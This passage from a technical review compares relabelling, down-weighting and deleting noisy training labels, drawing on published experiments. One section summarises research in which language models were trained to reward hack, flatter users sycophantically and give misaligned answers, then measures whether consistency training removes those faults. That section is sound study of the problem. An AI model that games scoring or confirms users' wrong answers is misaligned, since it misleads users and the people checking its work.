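| Pseudo-label is right | All images | 74.7% |
| Pseudo-label is wrong with high confidence | All images | 19.2% |

The first two figures are compatible because most of these images had correct labels. At most about a quarter were mislabelled, and the network had memorised nearly all of the wrong labels, so comparing the pseudo-label with the given label would not have exposed them. A check on 800 images from Clothing1M gave a similar result, although its reference labels came from a language model and may contain errors too.

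A high score means the given label dominates the target, so a bad pseudo-label does little additional harm. Pseudo-labels matter most for images whose given labels a method doubts. Fan and Li published counts for these images with their method, TRACE, and the last two rows below follow from those counts by subtraction.

| CIFAR-100N images | Number | Pseudo-label right | Pseudo-label repeats the wrong label |
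|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled, and TRACE doubted the label | 9,993 | 60.4% | 4.9% |
| Mislabelled, but TRACE did not doubt the label | 10,107 | 1.8% | 98.0% |
| Correctly labelled, but TRACE doubted the label | 473 | 3.7% | – |

Of the labels that TRACE flagged as suspect, 95% were wrong, but the pseudo-label was right for only 58% of those images. For about a third of the mislabelled images in the first row, the pseudo-label matched neither the given label nor the true class.

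### Scoring the two labels separately

TRACE gives the pseudo-label a score of its own. If s_g is the score of the given label and s_p the score of the pseudo-label, their weights are

a = s_g

b = (1 − s_g) × s_p.

The target is the average of the two labels with these weights. The example's influence on training is proportional to a + b, with a minimum of 0.2 before rescaling within each batch. The pseudo-label therefore has much effect only when the given label is doubtful and the pseudo-label itself scores well.

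By default, s_p is the highest probability in the pseudo-label. The score s_g combines the given label's loss, agreement between two networks, and a measure of whether an image keeps the same nearest neighbours from the network's early layers to its late ones. Fan and Li added this last measure because wrong labels distort the late layers most. On CIFAR-10 with 50% symmetric noise, they compared each mislabelled image with the average image of its given class and of its true class, as the network represents them. In the first block of layers, 29.0% of the mislabelled images were closer to their given class. In the last block, which feeds the prediction, 99.7% were. (A smaller network, MobileNetV2, was an exception, at 21% in its last block.)

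Suppose s_g is 0.1.

| Highest probability in the pseudo-label | Weights with a single score | Weights in TRACE | Pseudo-label's share of the TRACE target | Influence of the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.1 and 0.81 | 89% | 0.91 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.1 and 0.27 | 73% | 0.37 |

Even a doubtful pseudo-label makes up most of the target. The main protection is the example's reduced influence, which amounts to partly dropping it. The method offers hardly any protection against a confident but wrong pseudo-label, because s_p measures only confidence. Average confidence over perturbed views would probably work better for memorised labels, but Fan and Li did not test it.

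They added TRACE to four existing methods that use pseudo-labels. The gains are in percentage points of test accuracy.

| Method | Average gain, ten settings with artificial noise | Average gain, six sets of human labels |
|---|---|---|
| DivideMix | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| RoLR | 1.16 | 0.50 |
| DISC | 0.62 | Not reported |
| ANNE | 0.70 | 0.58 |

TRACE helped in all of these settings, but the separate score for the pseudo-label, s_p, contributed only a small part of the gain. On CIFAR-100 with 50% symmetric noise, TRACE raised RoLR's final accuracy from 74.71% to 76.22%. Adding s_p with everything else held fixed accounted for 0.24 of those 1.51 points.

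### Testing the pseudo-label with its own loss

*Is your noise correction noisy?* (Albert, Arazo and colleagues, 2022) filters the given labels first and then the pseudo-labels. Its method, PLS, fits two bell curves to the losses of the given labels, one for low losses and one for high. An image keeps its label if its probability of belonging to the low-loss curve is above 0.95.

For each remaining image, PLS makes two views by cropping and mirroring at random. It averages the two predictions, squares each probability and divides the results by the largest. This gives the pseudo-label ŷ. PLS then compares ŷ with the prediction p on the unaltered image:

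pseudo-loss = −Σ_k ŷ_k log p_k.

Here are three invented cases with two classes, "truck" and "frog":

| Average over the two views | Prediction on the unaltered image | Pseudo-loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 truck, 0.1 frog | 0.9 truck, 0.1 frog | 0.13 |
| 0.6 truck, 0.4 frog | 0.6 truck, 0.4 frog | 0.92 |
| 0.9 truck, 0.1 frog | 0.2 truck, 0.8 frog | 1.61 |

The pseudo-loss is high when the network is unsure or when its prediction changes between views, so it combines confidence with prediction consistency. PLS fits a second pair of bell curves to the pseudo-losses and weights each image in training by the probability that it belongs to the curve with the lower mean.

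In Albert and colleagues' experiment on CIFAR-100 with 40% of labels wrong, the pseudo-loss and confidence were about equally good at identifying correct pseudo-labels, although the paper's introduction describes the pseudo-loss as superior. The practical advantage of pseudo-losses is that they form two distinct groups, so nobody has to choose a threshold. Wrong pseudo-labels became harder to detect late in training. PLS also trains on crops and mirror images, so the network may make the same memorised mistake on all three views.

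The table gives test accuracy for three ways of treating suspect labels. The web images are from a benchmark with 40% web label noise.

| Treatment | CIFAR-100, 40% wrong | CIFAR-100, 20% wrong and 40% open-set | Web images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the given labels | 66.3% | 59.5% | 46.4% |
| Relabel all of them | 74.5% | 69.2% | 55.1% |
| Relabel, weighted by pseudo-loss | 75.6% | 69.5% | 55.7% |

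Unfiltered relabelling was far better than keeping the suspect labels, and the second filter added at most one point. Many wrong corrections are therefore tolerable if the suspect labels are even worse.

### How repeated relabelling strengthens an error

If a network trained on its own pseudo-labels fits a wrong one, it will tend to assign the same label again with more confidence. *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019) calls this overfitting to wrong pseudo-labels *confirmation bias*.

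Sharpening speeds up the reinforcement of a wrong correction. Suppose a network gives a picture of a truck a probability of 0.6 for "automobile" and 0.4 for "truck", and a method sharpens predictions by cubing the probabilities and rescaling them to sum to 1. The target for "automobile" is then 0.77. If the network fits that target exactly, the next target is 0.97, and the one after that is above 0.999. The network becomes almost certain of the wrong label without any new evidence about the picture. Sharpening strengthens correct pseudo-labels in the same way, so its overall effect depends on how many are correct to begin with.

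Li, Socher and Hoi designed *DivideMix* (2020) to limit confirmation bias. As in co-teaching, it trains two networks that each pick out suspect labels for the other, but it replaces those labels with pseudo-labels.

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, tracked DivideMix's predictions during training on CIFAR-10 with nominal 90% symmetric noise, which makes about 81% of labels wrong. After each pass, they counted how many predictions were right, how many repeated a wrong given label, and how many matched neither the given label nor the true one. Few predictions repeated a wrong label, so DivideMix largely avoided memorising the given errors. But throughout training, a large share of predictions matched neither label, because DivideMix had replaced many wrong labels with different wrong labels. The persistence of errors across the dataset is consistent with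 confirmation bias, but the counts do not measure whether the network became more confident in each error.

The paper's own method, RoLR, mixes the given label with the pseudo-label instead of discarding it. RoLR reached 92.8% test accuracy in this setting, compared with 76.0% for DivideMix. Most of that difference may come from stronger augmentation, since a version of DivideMix with the same augmentation reached 89.6%.

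Chen and colleagues also tested RoLR without mixing, so each example's target was either its given label or its pseudo-label. This made almost no difference from 20% to 80% noise, but at 90%, accuracy peaked at 73.8% and then collapsed to 23.9%. In some rounds the method had judged more than 95% of the given labels to be probably right, and the damage carried over into later rounds. The collapse involved errors in filtering as well as relabelling. Training one network instead of two lowered RoLR's best accuracy at 90% noise from 92.8% to 82.8%, which suggests that a second network corrects some of the first one's mistakes.

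Relabelling can make a dataset worse. In *Noise-Aware Framework for Correcting Corrupted Labels* (2026), a correction method called SIDYP sometimes did this.

### Training language models for consistency

Developers also train language models on their own answers, often choosing answers that the model gives consistently or rates highly. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested whether this strengthens bad behaviour that a model already has. They used seven open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and first trained each to show one of four faults:

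- reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in how a task is scored
- emergent misalignment, in which training on bad financial advice leads to harmful answers on other topics
- sycophancy, here confirming a user's wrong answer to an arithmetic problem
- a spurious correlation, here rating restaurant reviews by whether they mention the ambiance.

They then applied seven kinds of consistency training and measured the fault again. Five of these trained the model on its own answers to new prompts. For example, one picked the most confident of three answers, and another kept an answer only if it agreed with an answer in a different format. The other two, ACT and BCT, trained the model to react to a prompt containing a misleading cue as it would without the cue. ACT matched the model's internal activations, and BCT matched its outputs.

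The changes below are in percentage points, and a negative number means the fault became less common. The averages for the five methods cover models with up to 20 billion parameters.

| Fault | Runs that reduced it | Average change, five methods | ACT | BCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% | −9.1 | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | −1.8 | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Spurious correlation | 50% | −0.3 | +9.5 | −13.2 |
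| Sycophancy | 25% | +4.2 | +18.8 | +10.0 |

(Africa and Mani give a total of 602 runs, but the counts for the four faults add up to 682.)

Consistency training usually reduced reward hacking and emergent misalignment but increased sycophancy. Africa and Mani argue that this happened because the sycophantic answers followed one rigid template of validation and praise, while reward hacking took many forms. When they compared a small and a large model's answers to the same prompts, the answers differed about ten times more for reward hacking than for sycophancy. A consistency test does not remove a fault that stays the same across answers, just as it does not remove a wrong label that the network predicts on every view.

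A control experiment trained the model on its single most likely answer to each prompt, to separate the effect of training on its own answers from the effect of choosing among them. This reduced reward hacking by 7.1 points and left sycophancy almost unchanged (−0.7). Training on its own answers was therefore enough to reduce reward hacking, while the increase in sycophancy seems to come from selecting or revising answers. The evidence for the second point is weaker because only one of the five methods differed significantly from the control on sycophancy.

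The results also depended on the starting model. Sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in the base version of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model but did not rise in the version trained to follow instructions (−0.2). In the 70-billion-parameter models, reward hacking increased in all ten runs, by 23 points on average, while emergent misalignment decreased in all ten. Some of the large reductions from ACT and BCT may reflect general damage to the model. Models trained with these methods averaged 28% and 26% on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test where guessing scores 25%, compared with about 52% for the other five methods.

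Africa and Mani induced the faults deliberately, using only about 20 training examples for sycophancy, so naturally occurring faults may respond differently. An earlier study found that ACT and BCT reduced sycophancy, but its models usually gave sound answers when the misleading cue was absent. Consistency training carries over any errors in the reference answer, so that answer has to be good already.

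### When relabelling is better than dropping

By the same reasoning as in the earlier decision table, relabelling is better than dropping if a wrong label does less harm than losing 1/(1 − r) examples. The next table applies this rule to TRACE's pseudo-labels. There, r is the share of images with correct pseudo-labels among all those whose given labels TRACE flagged as suspect.

| Dataset and wrong labels | Pseudo-label right, doubted labels that were wrong | Pseudo-label right, all doubted labels | Relabel if a wrong label does less harm than losing |
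|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 50% random | 97.5% | 94.5% | 18 examples |
| CIFAR-10, 40% human | 95.8% | 94.4% | 18 examples |
| CIFAR-100, 20% random | 93.0% | 74.9% | 4.0 examples |
| CIFAR-100, 50% random | 84.7% | 74.2% | 3.9 examples |
| CIFAR-100, 80% random | 54.1% | 50.2% | 2.0 examples |
| CIFAR-100, 40% human | 60.4% | 57.8% | 2.4 examples |

These are averages, and a filter can do better by relabelling only the images with the strongest evidence. Several conditions favour relabelling:

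- There are few classes. Pseudo-labels were much more accurate with 10 classes than with 100. With two classes the replacement is certain once the given label is known to be wrong, but relabelling may still have little effect. In *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (2026), flipping suspect labels did not improve the model, partly because they made up less than 1% of the data and the test labels contained the same kinds of error.
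- The errors are scattered and not too common. On CIFAR-100, pseudo-labels were less accurate with 40% human errors than with 50% random ones, probably because people confuse similar classes and the network learns the same confusions.
- The network has not memorised the label it is correcting, or the pseudo-label comes from views that are new to it.
- The true class is on the list. Albert and colleagues also used pseudo-labels to teach the network which images belong together. Leaving wrong pseudo-labels in that step cost 3.1 points of accuracy when 40% of the images were open-set, but nothing when every image belonged to a known class.
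- Some labels are trustworthy. *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* recommends including a minimum number of correctly labelled examples in every batch, so that the network always has some targets that do not depend on its own predictions.

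## What dropping examples costs

Dropping an example removes its input as well as its label. This keeps a wrong label from misleading the model, but if the label was right, the model has one fewer example to learn from. One way to compare a large noisy dataset with a smaller, cleaner one is to estimate, for each, how many correctly labelled examples would train a model equally well.

### The worth of a noisy label

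With K classes and symmetric noise at rate e, n labels are worth about

n × (1 − Ke/(K − 1))²

clean ones. To see why, imagine that an annotator gives the true class with probability λ and otherwise picks one of the K classes at random, occasionally hitting the true one. The label is then wrong with probability e = (1 − λ)(K − 1)/K, which makes λ equal to 1 − Ke/(K − 1). On average, n such labels push the model towards the truth λ times as hard as n clean ones. Random fluctuations grow with √n in both cases, so the ratio of push to fluctuation is λ√n for the noisy set and √m for a clean set of m labels. The two are equal when m = λ²n.

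For two classes the formula becomes n(1 − 2e)². Angluin and Laird (1988) proved a result of this form in *Learning from Noisy Examples*. They showed that the number of examples sufficient to pick a nearly correct rule from a finite list grows with 1/(1 − 2e)². Compared with noise-free labels, that is about 1.6 times as many examples at 10% noise and 25 times as many at 40%. Only the looser argument above supports the version for K classes.

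That argument assumes that the errors are random, that all correct examples are equally useful, that an input without its label is useless, and that the model averages over similar examples instead of memorising each one. The first assumption is especially doubtful after filtering, because a filter catches scattered errors more easily than plausible ones, so the remaining noise is rarely symmetric. If the errors in each class all go to one other class, the two-class form is the better guide, even when there are many classes.

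For a set with R right and W wrong labels, the same formula can be written as

worth = (R − W/(K − 1))² / (R + W).

### Ten thousand labels, three treatments

The table applies this formula to 10,000 CIFAR-10 labels, using the accuracy rates that Shon and colleagues measured on transformed images with networks that had memorised their training labels. "Drop" means dropping each example if the prediction from its transformed views differs from the given label, and "relabel" means replacing every label with that prediction. The results are estimates from the formula, not findings of Shon and colleagues.

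| Nominal noise | Right labels | Do nothing | Drop | Relabel all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8,194 | 6,390 | 6,960 to 7,870 | 7,620 |
| 50% | 5,510 | 2,510 | 3,000 to 5,130 | 4,370 |
| 80% | 2,810 | 405 | 270 to 2,170 | 620 |

In the first row, 1,806 labels are wrong. Dropping examples keeps 7,867 of the correct labels (96.01%) and removes at least the 988 wrong labels for which the prediction returned to the true class. We can't tell how many of the other 818 wrong labels are kept, because the published rates do not separate predictions that stayed with the wrong label from those that moved to a third class. The remaining set is worth 6,960 clean labels if all 818 are kept and 7,870 if none are.

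At 20% noise, dropping beats relabelling only if fewer than about 210 of the 1,806 wrong labels pass the filter. At 80% noise, the limit is looser, about 3,180 of 7,190, because so many of the replacement labels are wrong. But if more than about 4,620 pass, dropping is worse than doing nothing.

These figures are based on the assumption that the surviving errors are symmetric. If all 818 surviving errors at 20% noise followed the two-class pattern, the low end of the range would fall from 6,960 to 5,720, below the value of the unfiltered set.

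### How accurate a filter has to be

By the same formula, removing one wrong label raises the worth of a set by λ² + 2λ/(K − 1), and removing one right label lowers it by 2λ − λ². Removing a small number of labels therefore pays if the share of them that are wrong exceeds

(1 − 1/K + e) / 2.

With ten classes and 20% symmetric noise, the figure is 55%. If all the errors in each class go to one other class, K is effectively 2 and the figure is 35%.

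The inverse of the share above estimates how many lost examples do as much harm as one wrong label, a number the earlier decision rule left open. It is 1.8 in the first case and 2.9 in the second, far below the 20 that a threshold of 0.95 implies. By this estimate, a label that is more likely right than wrong should usually stay. For the datasets on which Fan and Li tested TRACE, the same estimate is between 1.1 and 2.2, low enough in every case for relabelling the doubted examples to beat dropping them.

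The requirement is harder to meet when the noise rate is lower. A filter that catches 80% of the wrong labels in a ten-class dataset must keep at least the following share of the correct labels to break even.

| Noise rate | Errors spread over nine classes | Errors all in one other class |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 98% | 95% |
| 5% | 95% | 88% |
| 20% | 81% | 58% |
| 40% | 65% | 30% |

A filter that catches every wrong label can leave a worse training set than no filter, because it may also discard many correctly labeled examples. In an example adapted from *Improving Label Error Detection and Elimination with Uncertainty Quantification* (Jakubik, Voessing and colleagues, 2025), 5,000 of 50,000 labels are wrong. One filter catches all 5,000, but only a quarter of the labels it flags are wrong, so it also discards 15,000 correctly labeled examples and leaves 30,000 clean ones. Another catches only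 70% of the wrong labels, but 35% of the labels it flags are wrong. It discards 6,500 correctly labeled examples and leaves a set as useful as about 36,700 clean examples if the errors are spread over nine classes, or 34,200 if they are concentrated. The unfiltered set is as useful as 39,500 clean examples if the errors are spread out and 32,000 if they are concentrated, so the filter that catches every wrong label gives the worst result in both cases.

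### A classifier that may abstain

Thulasidasan, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2019), in *Combating Label Noise in Deep Learning Using Abstention*, ran an experiment that tests the formula directly, because they compared their filter with a perfect one. They gave a network one extra output, for abstaining. If a is the probability of that output, the loss on an example is

(1 − a) × (cross-entropy over the real classes) + α × log(1/(1 − a)),

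where the probabilities of the real classes are first rescaled to sum to 1. Abstaining reduces the first term but incurs the penalty in the second. Suppose a is 0.2. If the given label has 10% of the remaining probability, the network abstains more whenever α is below 1.84. If the label has 90%, it does so only when α is below 0.08. Training starts without abstention, then allows it with a small α that rises gradually, so the network at first abstains on all but the easiest examples and later only on the most confusing ones.

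To clean a dataset, Thulasidasan and colleagues stopped training the network when its accuracy on a clean validation set was highest. They then ignored the abstaining output and dropped the examples whose given labels the network still failed to predict. They trained a new network on the remaining examples, with enough passes to keep the number of updates about equal. Here are their results on CIFAR-100 with a large network, along with each training set's value under the formula.

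| Labels randomised | No cleaning | Abstention filter | Perfect filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 71.2% (worth 32,000) | 75.8% (36,100) | 78.8% (40,100) |
| 40% | 65.2% (18,000) | 68.2% (21,100) | 76.2% (30,200) |
| 60% | 57.6% (8,000) | 59.4% (10,600) | 72.1% (20,300) |
| 80% | 30.4% (2,000) | 34.1% (2,900) | 63.1% (10,400) |

The formula ranks the three options correctly within each row but makes two mistakes across rows. One is that it predicts slightly higher accuracy for the uncleaned set with 20% randomised labels than for the 30,200 clean labels in the second row, when the uncleaned set's accuracy is actually 5 points lower. This is probably because the network memorised the wrong labels, which the formula assumes doesn't happen. If so, leaving the labels uncleaned is worse than the formula predicts, at least for a network trained to the end.

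The images that the abstention filter keeps are less useful than the same number of correct images taken at random, because it tends to discard hard ones. At 40%, it kept 21,500 examples with only 1% wrong, and the new network trained on them reached 68.2%. The perfect filter at 60% left slightly fewer examples, 20,300, but the network trained on them reached 72.1%.

At 80% label noise, the filter removed 87% of the data, leaving 65 images per class, a third of them mislabelled. A rival method did slightly better, with 35% accuracy. Thulasidasan and colleagues suggest that too few examples per class remained. That is only part of the explanation, since the perfect filter reached 63.1% with about 104 images per class. The abstention filter also discarded more than half of the correct labels and kept many wrong ones. Training on the filtered data still beat training on all the data by 3.6 points.

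### When removal raised accuracy and when it did not

Jakubik and colleagues varied the filter's accuracy on a fixed dataset. They added errors between similar classes, such as cats labelled "dog", and ran several versions of confident learning, which uses one threshold per class. The strict version below drops a label only if at least three of four detectors flag it. For most CIFAR-10 classes, all the added errors went to one other class, so the table uses the two-class form.

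| Dataset and noise | Filter | Flagged labels that were wrong | Worth before and after | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 5% | Standard | 34% | 40,500 → 42,400 | 89.2% → 91.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 20% | Standard | 48% | 18,000 → 26,000 | 76.6% → 86.0% |
| CIFAR-100, 5% | Standard | 14% | 40,500 → 33,100 | 69.6% → 68.0% |
| CIFAR-100, 5% | Strict | 22% | 40,500 → 39,000 | 69.6% → 70.4% |
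| CIFAR-100, 10% | Standard | 25% | 32,000 → 29,600 | 66.3% → 66.1% |
| CIFAR-100, 10% | Strict | 35% | 32,000 → 34,400 | 66.3% → 69.3% |
| CIFAR-100, 20% | Standard | 38% | 18,000 → 22,400 | 58.6% → 63.0% |
| CIFAR-100, 20% | Strict | 49% | 18,000 → 25,600 | 58.6% → 65.0% |

The formula predicts the direction of the change in seven of the eight rows. In the other, it predicts a small loss, but accuracy rose by 0.8 points. The symmetric form would have done much worse. For CIFAR-10 at 20% noise, it predicts a slight loss, from 30,200 to 28,900, but accuracy rose by 9.4 points. Choosing the right form requires knowing which classes the wrong labels fall in.

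On MNIST, where the filters made few mistakes, removing examples changed accuracy by at most half a point. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of 100,000 photographs in 200 classes, every filter lowered accuracy, by 1 to 6.5 points. Some loss is plausible because these filters removed many correct labels. But the comparison deserves little weight, because accuracy without filtering stayed oddly steady at about 60% as the noise rose from 5% to 20%.

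Removing examples seemed to hurt in a case reported in Chen's (2026) bachelor's thesis, *Understanding Label Errors and Ambiguous Samples in Earth Observation Benchmarks*. Chen applied confident learning to EuroSAT, a set of 27,000 satellite images in ten land-use classes. Chen inspected all 425 images that the method flagged and judged 56 to be clearly mislabelled, 149 ambiguous and 220 acceptable. The F1 scores below are averages over the ten classes. The first column of scores is for one split of the data, and the second is the average over three.

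| Treatment of the training set | Images removed, first split | F1, first split | F1, three splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 96.76% | 95.93% |
| Remove everything flagged | 302 | 96.27% | 95.69% |
| Remove clear errors | 39 | 96.19% | 96.35% |
| Remove clear errors and ambiguous images | 141 | 97.18% | 96.75% |
| Remove clear errors, halve the weight of ambiguous images | 39 | 96.26% | 96.57% |

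Removing every flagged image gave a lower score than no cleaning, as the formula would predict when only 39 of the 302 flagged labels are clearly wrong. But the predicted loss is equivalent to losing about 1% of the training set, which should hardly be visible. A second run of the same removal on the same split scored 96.02% instead of 96.27%, and scores varied between splits by more than most of the differences in the table. Removing just 33 of the top-ranked images also appeared to lower the score more than removing 137. The thesis is good evidence that confident learning flags many acceptable labels, but weak evidence that deleting them does harm.

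In *An assessment of data-centric methods for label noise identification in remote sensing*, Kröber, Hoxha and Roscher (2026) found large benefits from filtering on some of the same images. They used a 2,700-image subset of EuroSAT and a second satellite dataset, and replaced 10% to 70% of the training labels with wrong ones. They then removed the labels flagged by confident learning and by two other filters. One of these, TopoFilter, keeps images that form dense clusters in the network's internal representation. The other averages, over the course of training, the given label's score minus the highest score of any other label.

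| Wrong labels added | Average change in accuracy from removal |
|---|---|
| 10% | +2.6 points |
| 30% | +11.2 points |
| 50% | +15.5 points |
| 70% | +4.1 points |

The results differ from Chen's mostly because of the noise rate. At 10% noise, removal recovered most of the 3.7 points lost to label errors. EuroSAT's own labels have far fewer errors, so there was little to recover.

At 70% noise, the average combines gains and losses in accuracy. When the errors were spread over many classes, confident learning still raised accuracy. TopoFilter and the margin method overestimated the noise and sometimes left less than 10% of the training data. TopoFilter could then lower accuracy even though the remaining labels were cleaner. For EuroSAT, 10% is about 216 images, or 22 per class. The formula can fail to predict such losses, because by its measure 200 clean labels are still worth more than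 2,160 labels at 70% noise. It doesn't account for what a network learns from the images themselves, which matters most when few are left.

When the label errors were concentrated in a few classes, the filters could no longer reduce the noise at the 70% noise level, and removing examples usually lowered accuracy. A class can then have more wrong labels of one kind than correct labels.

Kertész (2021), in *Automated Cleanup of the ImageNet Dataset*, combined the judgements of eight networks to relabel 8.6% of ImageNet's 1.28 million training images and remove 3.7%. Three small networks trained on the result gained 0.4 to 2.4 points. The gains are hard to interpret, because relabelling may account for most of them and Kertész measured accuracy on a validation set cleaned by similar means. Even with a dataset this large, early trials that removed more images lowered accuracy. The paper reports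 the loss inconsistently, as 1.5 to 2.5 points from removing 8–15% of the images in one place and 0.5 to 1.5 points from removing 5–15% in another. Kertész attributes the loss to removing mislabelled images that still help a network learn visual features. Another possible reason is that many of the removed labels were right.

### More examples or more labels per example

A team with a budget for annotation can also send doubtful examples back for more labels instead of dropping them. In *Quantity vs Quality*, Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2022) compared labelling new examples once with labelling fewer examples several times and taking a majority vote. They simulated an annotator who mislabelled MNIST digits at a fixed rate, and counted how many labels a network needed to reach a given accuracy.

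| Labels per image, 20% noise | To reach 98% | To reach 99% | To reach 99.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05 million | 28.4 million | Not reached |
| 3 | 1.05 million | 5.5 million | 63.8 million |
| 5 | 1.65 million | 8.2 million | 63.0 million |
| 15 | 5.35 million | 22.4 million | Not reached |

One label per image was enough for a rough classifier, but the last percentage point of accuracy required more reliable labels. The best fixed number of labels per image rose with the noise, from 5 at 20% and 40% noise to 11 at 60% and 15 at 80%. At 80% noise, networks trained on one or three labels per image learned nothing.

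The clean-label formula predicts the opposite. At 20% noise, three labels on three different images are worth 1.8 clean ones, while a majority vote on a single image is worth at most one. But MNIST has only 60,000 training images, and the simulated annotator gave them fresh labels on every pass. After the first 60,000 labels there were no new images to label, so the experiment mostly compares voting on labels with training on them one at a time. A second experiment, on predicting which of two poker hands was more likely to win, avoids this problem because new hands were plentiful. Few labels per hand gave faster progress at first, but a moderate number gave a better final result, so the formula probably overrates noisy labels for a network close to its best accuracy.

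The schedule for collecting labels also mattered. At 20% noise, starting with one label per image and later moving to three and then five reached 99.3% after 27 million labels. It took 15 million when each image received more labels only until they passed a statistical test showing they were unlikely to be random.

### Using no labels at all

The extreme case is to discard every given label and train on consistency alone. Uscidda, Tintore Gazulla and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Art of Interrogation* with a 7-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images. They used true-or-false questions, such as whether one object is to the left of another, closer to the camera or larger.

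Each change to a question had a known effect on the answer. Mirroring the photograph reverses "left of", while cropping around the objects leaves it unchanged. The model answered the original and the changed question eight times each. An algorithm paired the two sets of answers to produce as many contradictions as possible, and reinforcement learning rewarded the pairs that were still consistent. A model that guesses would be rewarded half the time with random pairing, but only about a fifth of the time with this pairing.

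For comparison, Uscidda and colleagues trained the same model with rewards for matching the labels, some of which they had flipped at random. The model was right 60.6% of the time before either kind of training.

| Training signal | Accuracy | Worth of each label by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 86.5% | 1.00 |
| Labels with 10% flipped | 84.1% | 0.64 |
| Consistency, no labels | 83.8% | – |
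| Labels with 20% flipped | 82.6% | 0.36 |
| Labels with 30% flipped | 79.6% | 0.16 |
| Labels with 40% flipped | 76.4% | 0.04 |

Labels still performed slightly better than consistency at 10% noise, but consistency performed better from 20%. Interpolating between these two results puts the crossover near 12% noise, where each label is worth slightly less than 0.6 clean labels. Uscidda and colleagues expect the crossover to come at a lower noise level with real annotation errors, which cluster on hard examples.

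A model that confused left and right in every photograph would pass the mirror test. The method worked because the model already had some ability at these tasks and its mistakes were inconsistent. The study also didn't filter any labels, so it shows only that poor labels can be worse than no labels when the model is capable and the answers change in known ways.

### Alternatives to deletion

The formula extends to examples of unequal reliability. If a given label is right with probability q, the best weight for it in training is proportional to

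λ = (Kq − 1)/(K − 1),

and each example then adds λ² to the worth of the set. This is never negative, so with accurate probabilities and random errors, down-weighting is always at least as good as deletion. The two are equal only when q has fallen to 1/K, where the label is no better than a guess.

Suppose a ten-class dataset has 8,000 labels that are 98% reliable and 2,000 that are 40% reliable.

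| Treatment of the 2,000 doubtful labels | Worth of the whole set |
|---|---|
| Full weight | 7,210 |
| Deletion | 7,650 |
| Half weight | 7,830 |
| Best weight, about a third | 7,870 |

Most of the gain comes from reducing the influence of doubtful labels, and the exact weight matters little. This may be why Chen found no clear difference between halving the weight of ambiguous images and removing them. A smooth weight like SoftMatch's helps mainly when many examples fall near the threshold.

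Deleting an example also discards its input, which is the larger loss. With 10,400 clean CIFAR-100 labels and no other images, the network of Thulasidasan and colleagues reached 63.1% accuracy. With 10,000 clean labels and the remaining training images unlabelled, FixMatch reached 77.8%. Even with 400 labels it reached 53.6%, far above the 34.1% from training on the 6,500 examples kept by the abstention filter. The training methods differed in other ways, and the FixMatch labels were all correct, but gaps this large suggest that a filter that rejects much of a dataset should remove only the labels and keep the images.

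The argument for keeping the images weakens as more correct labels remain, and it does not apply to images that belong to none of the classes. It is strongest when deletion would empty a class. In another experiment, Thulasidasan and colleagues randomised the labels of every monkey image in the training set, and the network learned to abstain on monkeys. They did not delete the images it abstained on, because that would have left no monkeys to learn from.

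## Which correct examples are lost

A filter with 90% clean retention may lose a tenth of the correct labels in every class, or it may remove all the correct labels in one class and keep nearly all the others. Losses tend to be uneven because some correct labels are much more likely than others to fail the consistency test.

Rare examples are at risk because the network has to memorise them. If a training set has only one picture of a truck carrying a boat, no similar pictures support its label, and the prediction can be as fragile as one for a memorised wrong label. This happened with Kumar's birds against unusual backgrounds. Examples near a class boundary are at risk because a small change can move them across it. A pickup might get a probability of 0.52 for "truck" and 0.48 for "automobile", and a slight increase in brightness could reverse the order. Examples are also at risk when their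 class depends on a detail that the perturbation removes.

### A class that blur erases

Suppose a set of clothing pictures has the classes "corduroy" and "velvet". In brown cloth, the only visible difference is corduroy's ridges, which are 4 pixels apart. Gaussian blur with radius σ (the standard deviation, in pixels) reduces the contrast of a pattern that repeats every P pixels to a share

exp(−2π²σ²/P²)

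of its original value. The table compares the ridges with the folds of the garment, which are 40 pixels apart.

| Blur radius | Contrast left in the ridges | Contrast left in the folds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 pixels | 73% | 99.7% |
| 1 pixel | 29% | 99% |
| 2 pixels | 0.7% | 95% |

With a blur of 2 pixels, a person would still see a brown jacket, but the corduroy would look like velvet. If the network has memorised its training labels, a filter using this blur would probably make the following decisions.

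| Cloth | Given label | Prediction, original | Prediction, blurred | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corduroy | Corduroy | Corduroy | Velvet | Relabel as velvet (wrong) |
| Corduroy | Velvet | Velvet | Velvet | Keep (wrong) |
| Velvet | Velvet | Velvet | Velvet | Keep (right) |
| Velvet | Corduroy | Corduroy | Velvet | Relabel as velvet (right) |

The filter handles every velvet jacket correctly but every corduroy one incorrectly. Extra blurred views would not help, because they would all show smooth cloth without ridges and the average prediction would be just as confident. Mirroring the image or changing its brightness would leave the ridges intact. Tuning the blur on trusted held-out images can also miss the problem unless accuracy is measured separately for each class. If corduroy makes up 2% of the images, overall accuracy falls by at most 2 points.

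### Why rare labels have to be memorised

Liu (2021), in *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise*, analysed what memorisation does for inputs of different frequency, building on earlier theory by Feldman. Let l be the number of times an input, or something nearly identical to it, appears among n training examples. The theory gives a lower bound on the error of any learning algorithm:

error ≥ (lowest achievable error) + Σ_l τ_l × (expected number of inputs with l appearances that the model gets wrong).

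The weight τ_l is the expected true frequency of an input that appeared l times in training. For an input that appeared once,

τ₁ ≥ w/(7n),

where w is the share of all data that consists of inputs with frequencies between 1/(2n) and 1/n. With 50,000 training examples and w equal to 20%, getting 5,000 of these one-off inputs wrong adds at least 0.3 percentage points to the error. Each one matters very little, but there can be many of them. A model has no similar examples from which to work out their labels, so it can only get them right reliably by memorising them.

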